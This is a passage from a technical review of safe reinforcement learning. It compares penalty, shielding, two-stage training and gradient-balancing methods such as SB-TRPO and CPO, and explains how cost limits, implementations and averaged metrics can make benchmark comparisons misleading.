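| PS2-RL | 0.53 m | 100% | 0 | 0.59 m | 100% | 0 |

The results come from ten training runs per method, each tested on 1,000 episodes. The errors are the vehicle's sideways distance from the curve and the drone's distance from the reference position.

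A vehicle that stays in the lane cannot follow the curve exactly, because the curve swings 2.5 metres to each side and the lane ends at 1.8 metres. Even if the vehicle tracked the curve perfectly inside the lane and drove along the edge whenever the curve went outside, its root-mean-square error would be about 0.35 metres. PS2-RL reached 0.53 metres without a violation, so the smallest error a safe vehicle can achieve lies between 0.35 and 0.53 metres.

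The agent with a penalty of 1,000 had a sideways error of 1.11 metres, and it also tracked speed and heading less well than PS2-RL. At least half of that error was therefore avoidable. Some of the excess may be due to soft actor-critic's reward for acting randomly, which encourages an agent to keep its distance from danger.

The failure of the smaller penalty was predictable. At the widest point of the curve, staying in the lane means an error of 0.7 metres, which lowers the task reward by about 7.6 per step. A penalty of 1 is too small to outweigh that loss, while a penalty of 1,000 is more than a hundred times the loss. By this estimate, a penalty of about 20 should be enough for the best policy, but Yun and colleagues did not test any value between 1 and 1,000. Both penalties they tested performed worse than PS2-RL, but a well-chosen fixed penalty might have done better than either of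 those two.

The comparison also favours PS2-RL because its safety mechanism uses exact equations of motion, whereas the penalty agents learn from experience. PS2-RL's lower error still shows that better safe policies exist. In the drone task, it tracked the loop more closely than the agent with a penalty of 1, even though that agent was free to fly above the limit. Staying safe therefore cannot explain that agent's errors.

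A safety mechanism can be needlessly restrictive. With a simpler, hand-designed backup policy, PS2-RL was still completely safe in the lane task, but its error rose from 0.53 to 0.97 metres because the backup policy could recover from fewer states. In the drone task, adding the correction only after training also preserved safety, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse than when the agent trained with the correction in place.

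### Learning the task first

A penalty can stop an agent from learning the skills it needs for the safe policy. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, address this by training in two stages. They divide the reward into task terms and terms for desirable behaviour, such as smooth movement, and combine them with a weight w:

reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

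Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent trains with w = 0, so only the task counts.
2. The program watches the average task reward. It ends the first stage when this average has stopped rising and is at least 1.5 times what a random policy earned.
3. The program raises w gradually to its target value, over 200,000 steps in the main experiments.
4. The agent continues to learn from old experience as well as new. The program stores the two parts of the reward separately, so it can recalculate the reward for old steps with the current weight.

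The researchers compared this method with training on the full reward from the start, using two standard algorithms and three runs per setting. On four robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, the method raised the average success rate from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent. On a mobile robot task, it raised the average from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent across three target weights. The timing of the switch mattered little, as long as the first stage was long enough for the agent to learn the task.

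With a target weight of 0.75, the behaviour terms counted three times as much as the task reward, and success on the robot-arm tasks fell to almost zero with or without the two stages. An agent that learns a task in the first stage and abandons it in the second may do so because doing nothing scores higher under the full reward. If so, better training cannot fix the problem, and the designer would have to change the weight.

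Most of the added terms in these experiments concerned smoothness and effort, so the results are only indirect evidence about avoiding hazards. In the first stage, the agent trains without any penalty and has no reason to avoid accidents, so the method is best suited to simulators. On the lava grid, the first stage would teach the agent to walk straight through the lava, and the agent would then have to discover the detour. The approach should help most when the safe and unsafe policies share a difficult skill, such as walking.

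### When reward and safety pull in different directions

Other methods change how the agent uses reward and cost in each update. A *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves a quantity fastest. If the gradients for reward and safety are more than 90 degrees apart, a small step along either one makes the other quantity worse.

*SB-TRPO* gives a small example of what can go wrong when CPO ignores reward to bring the cost back within the limit. An agent can enter a room with two doors, one leading to a reward and the other to harm. The best policy is to enter and always take the good door. But as long as the agent sometimes picks the bad door, entering more often increases the expected cost, so CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter. If the agent enters half the time at the start of training, it can never earn more than half the best return.

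*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging the reward and safety gradients when a training step aims to improve both. If the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, the method first removes from each the part that works against the other.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). Their plain average is (0, 0.5), and a small step in that direction improves safety but leaves reward unchanged. Removing from each gradient the part that conflicts with the other gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.25, 0.75). A small step in this direction improves both reward and safety.

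This works only while the policy is below the frontier. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, removing the conflicting component leaves no update, and no small step can improve both quantities. These methods can therefore reduce the return lost to poor learning, but not the loss that safety requires.

SB-TRPO calculates the step that would most improve reward and the step that would most reduce cost. It then mixes them so that the predicted fall in cost is at least a fixed share, normally 75 per cent, of the largest fall available. Suppose the cost step would lower the cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. The mixture must lower the cost by 1.5, so it is five-sixths cost step and one-sixth reward step. If the reward step alone lowers the cost by 1.5 or more, the agent takes it unchanged.

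The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, an ideal version of this rule reaches the lowest possible cost and then the highest return available at that cost. The practical version uses estimated gradients, so the proof does not cover it. In a task where a Car robot drives in a circle, most of SB-TRPO's updates were 60 to 70 degrees from the reward gradient, while most of CPO's were at 90 degrees or more. This supports the explanation that, for much of its training, CPO updates the policy without regard to reward.

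Reward and safety traded off along an almost straight line when SB-TRPO's required share was changed between 60 and 90 per cent, and most of the other methods fell below that line. The comparison left out Gu and colleagues' method because its code was not public, so it is unclear which way of handling the conflict works better.

### How comparisons can mislead

The cost limit can affect how safe a method appears more than the method's design does. When the SB-TRPO paper raised the other methods' limit from 0 to 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without gaining much more reward. On the harder tasks, they gained modestly more reward but were clearly less safe. If a paper gave its own method a limit of 0 and its competitors a limit of 25, the differences in results would therefore mostly reflect the limits.

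A fair comparison requires tuning the penalty as much as the method it is compared with. Neither Yun and colleagues nor Dalal and colleagues tuned the size of their penalties. Such experiments can show that a poorly chosen penalty performs badly, but they give little evidence of how well a tuned one would perform.

Changing when an episode ends can also favour one method. The learned penalty from Nangue Tasse and colleagues worked well when touching a hazard ended the episode. In the original Safety Gym task, the robot keeps driving after it touches a hazard. Training with the penalty still caused less harm there than training with competing methods, but the robot struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards.

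Results also depend on how an algorithm is implemented. Ji and colleagues ran several implementations of the same algorithms and calculated the ratio of average return to average cost. CPO scored 0.56 in their code, 0.27 in OpenAI's and 0.17 in a third version. Lagrangian TRPO scored 0.51 in their code and 0.40 in OpenAI's. On this rough measure, Lagrangian TRPO did better than CPO in OpenAI's code but worse in Ji and colleagues' code, so OpenAI's surprising result in 2019 may partly reflect how it implemented CPO.

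Averages can hide rare but large violations. In the lane task, CPO had more than twice as many safe episodes as the Lagrangian method, but its worst violation took the vehicle almost 77 metres outside the lane, compared with about 1 metre for the other method. CPO's error of 2.51 metres is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the training runs. The ordinary mean was 4.83 metres.

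In the Safety-Gymnasium results above, SB-TRPO and Lagrangian TRPO averaged almost the same number of unsafe steps per episode, 18 and 17. But SB-TRPO had violations in 32 per cent of its episodes, with about 56 unsafe steps in each, while Lagrangian TRPO had them in 21 per cent, with about 81 in each. Which is safer depends on whether the harm comes from the first contact or builds up over time.

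Combining safety and reward in a single score can introduce errors. *SB-TRPO* reports a "safe reward" that counts the return of any episode with a violation as 0. This lowers the score when the return is positive but raises it when the return is negative. For example, an unsafe episode with a return of −2 counts as 0, while a safe episode with the same return counts as −2.

### What a fair comparison would report

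Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return and cost, along with the cost rate over all of training. All three are averages, though, and describe a method at only one setting.

A fairer comparison would vary each method's main setting, such as its penalty, cost limit or required share of cost reduction, and plot the resulting returns against failure rates. If one method achieves a return of 10 with a failure rate of 5 per cent and another achieves 8 with a failure rate of 1 per cent, neither is better on both measures. The researcher needs to know the first method's return when its failure rate is also 1 per cent. The comparison should also include a fixed penalty, tuned with as many trial runs as the other methods.

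Comparison with two simple agents makes the results easier to interpret. One has no safety term and gives an estimate of the return available without restrictions. The other does nothing, and any trained agent that it dominates on return and safety has clearly failed to learn. All methods should have the same rules for ending an episode, and the report should say which methods start with a model of the environment, recorded data or a pre-trained policy. It should also include the accidents and computing time involved in producing those starting resources.

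For each training run, researchers should report the share of episodes with any violation and the worst violation, as well as the average cost. They also need to run enough test episodes to detect the failure rate they care about. The SB-TRPO results average the last 50 episodes in each of five runs, or 250 in total. A policy that fails on average once in 100 episodes has about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 250 episodes without a failure, and one that fails once in 1,000 has about a 78 per cent chance.
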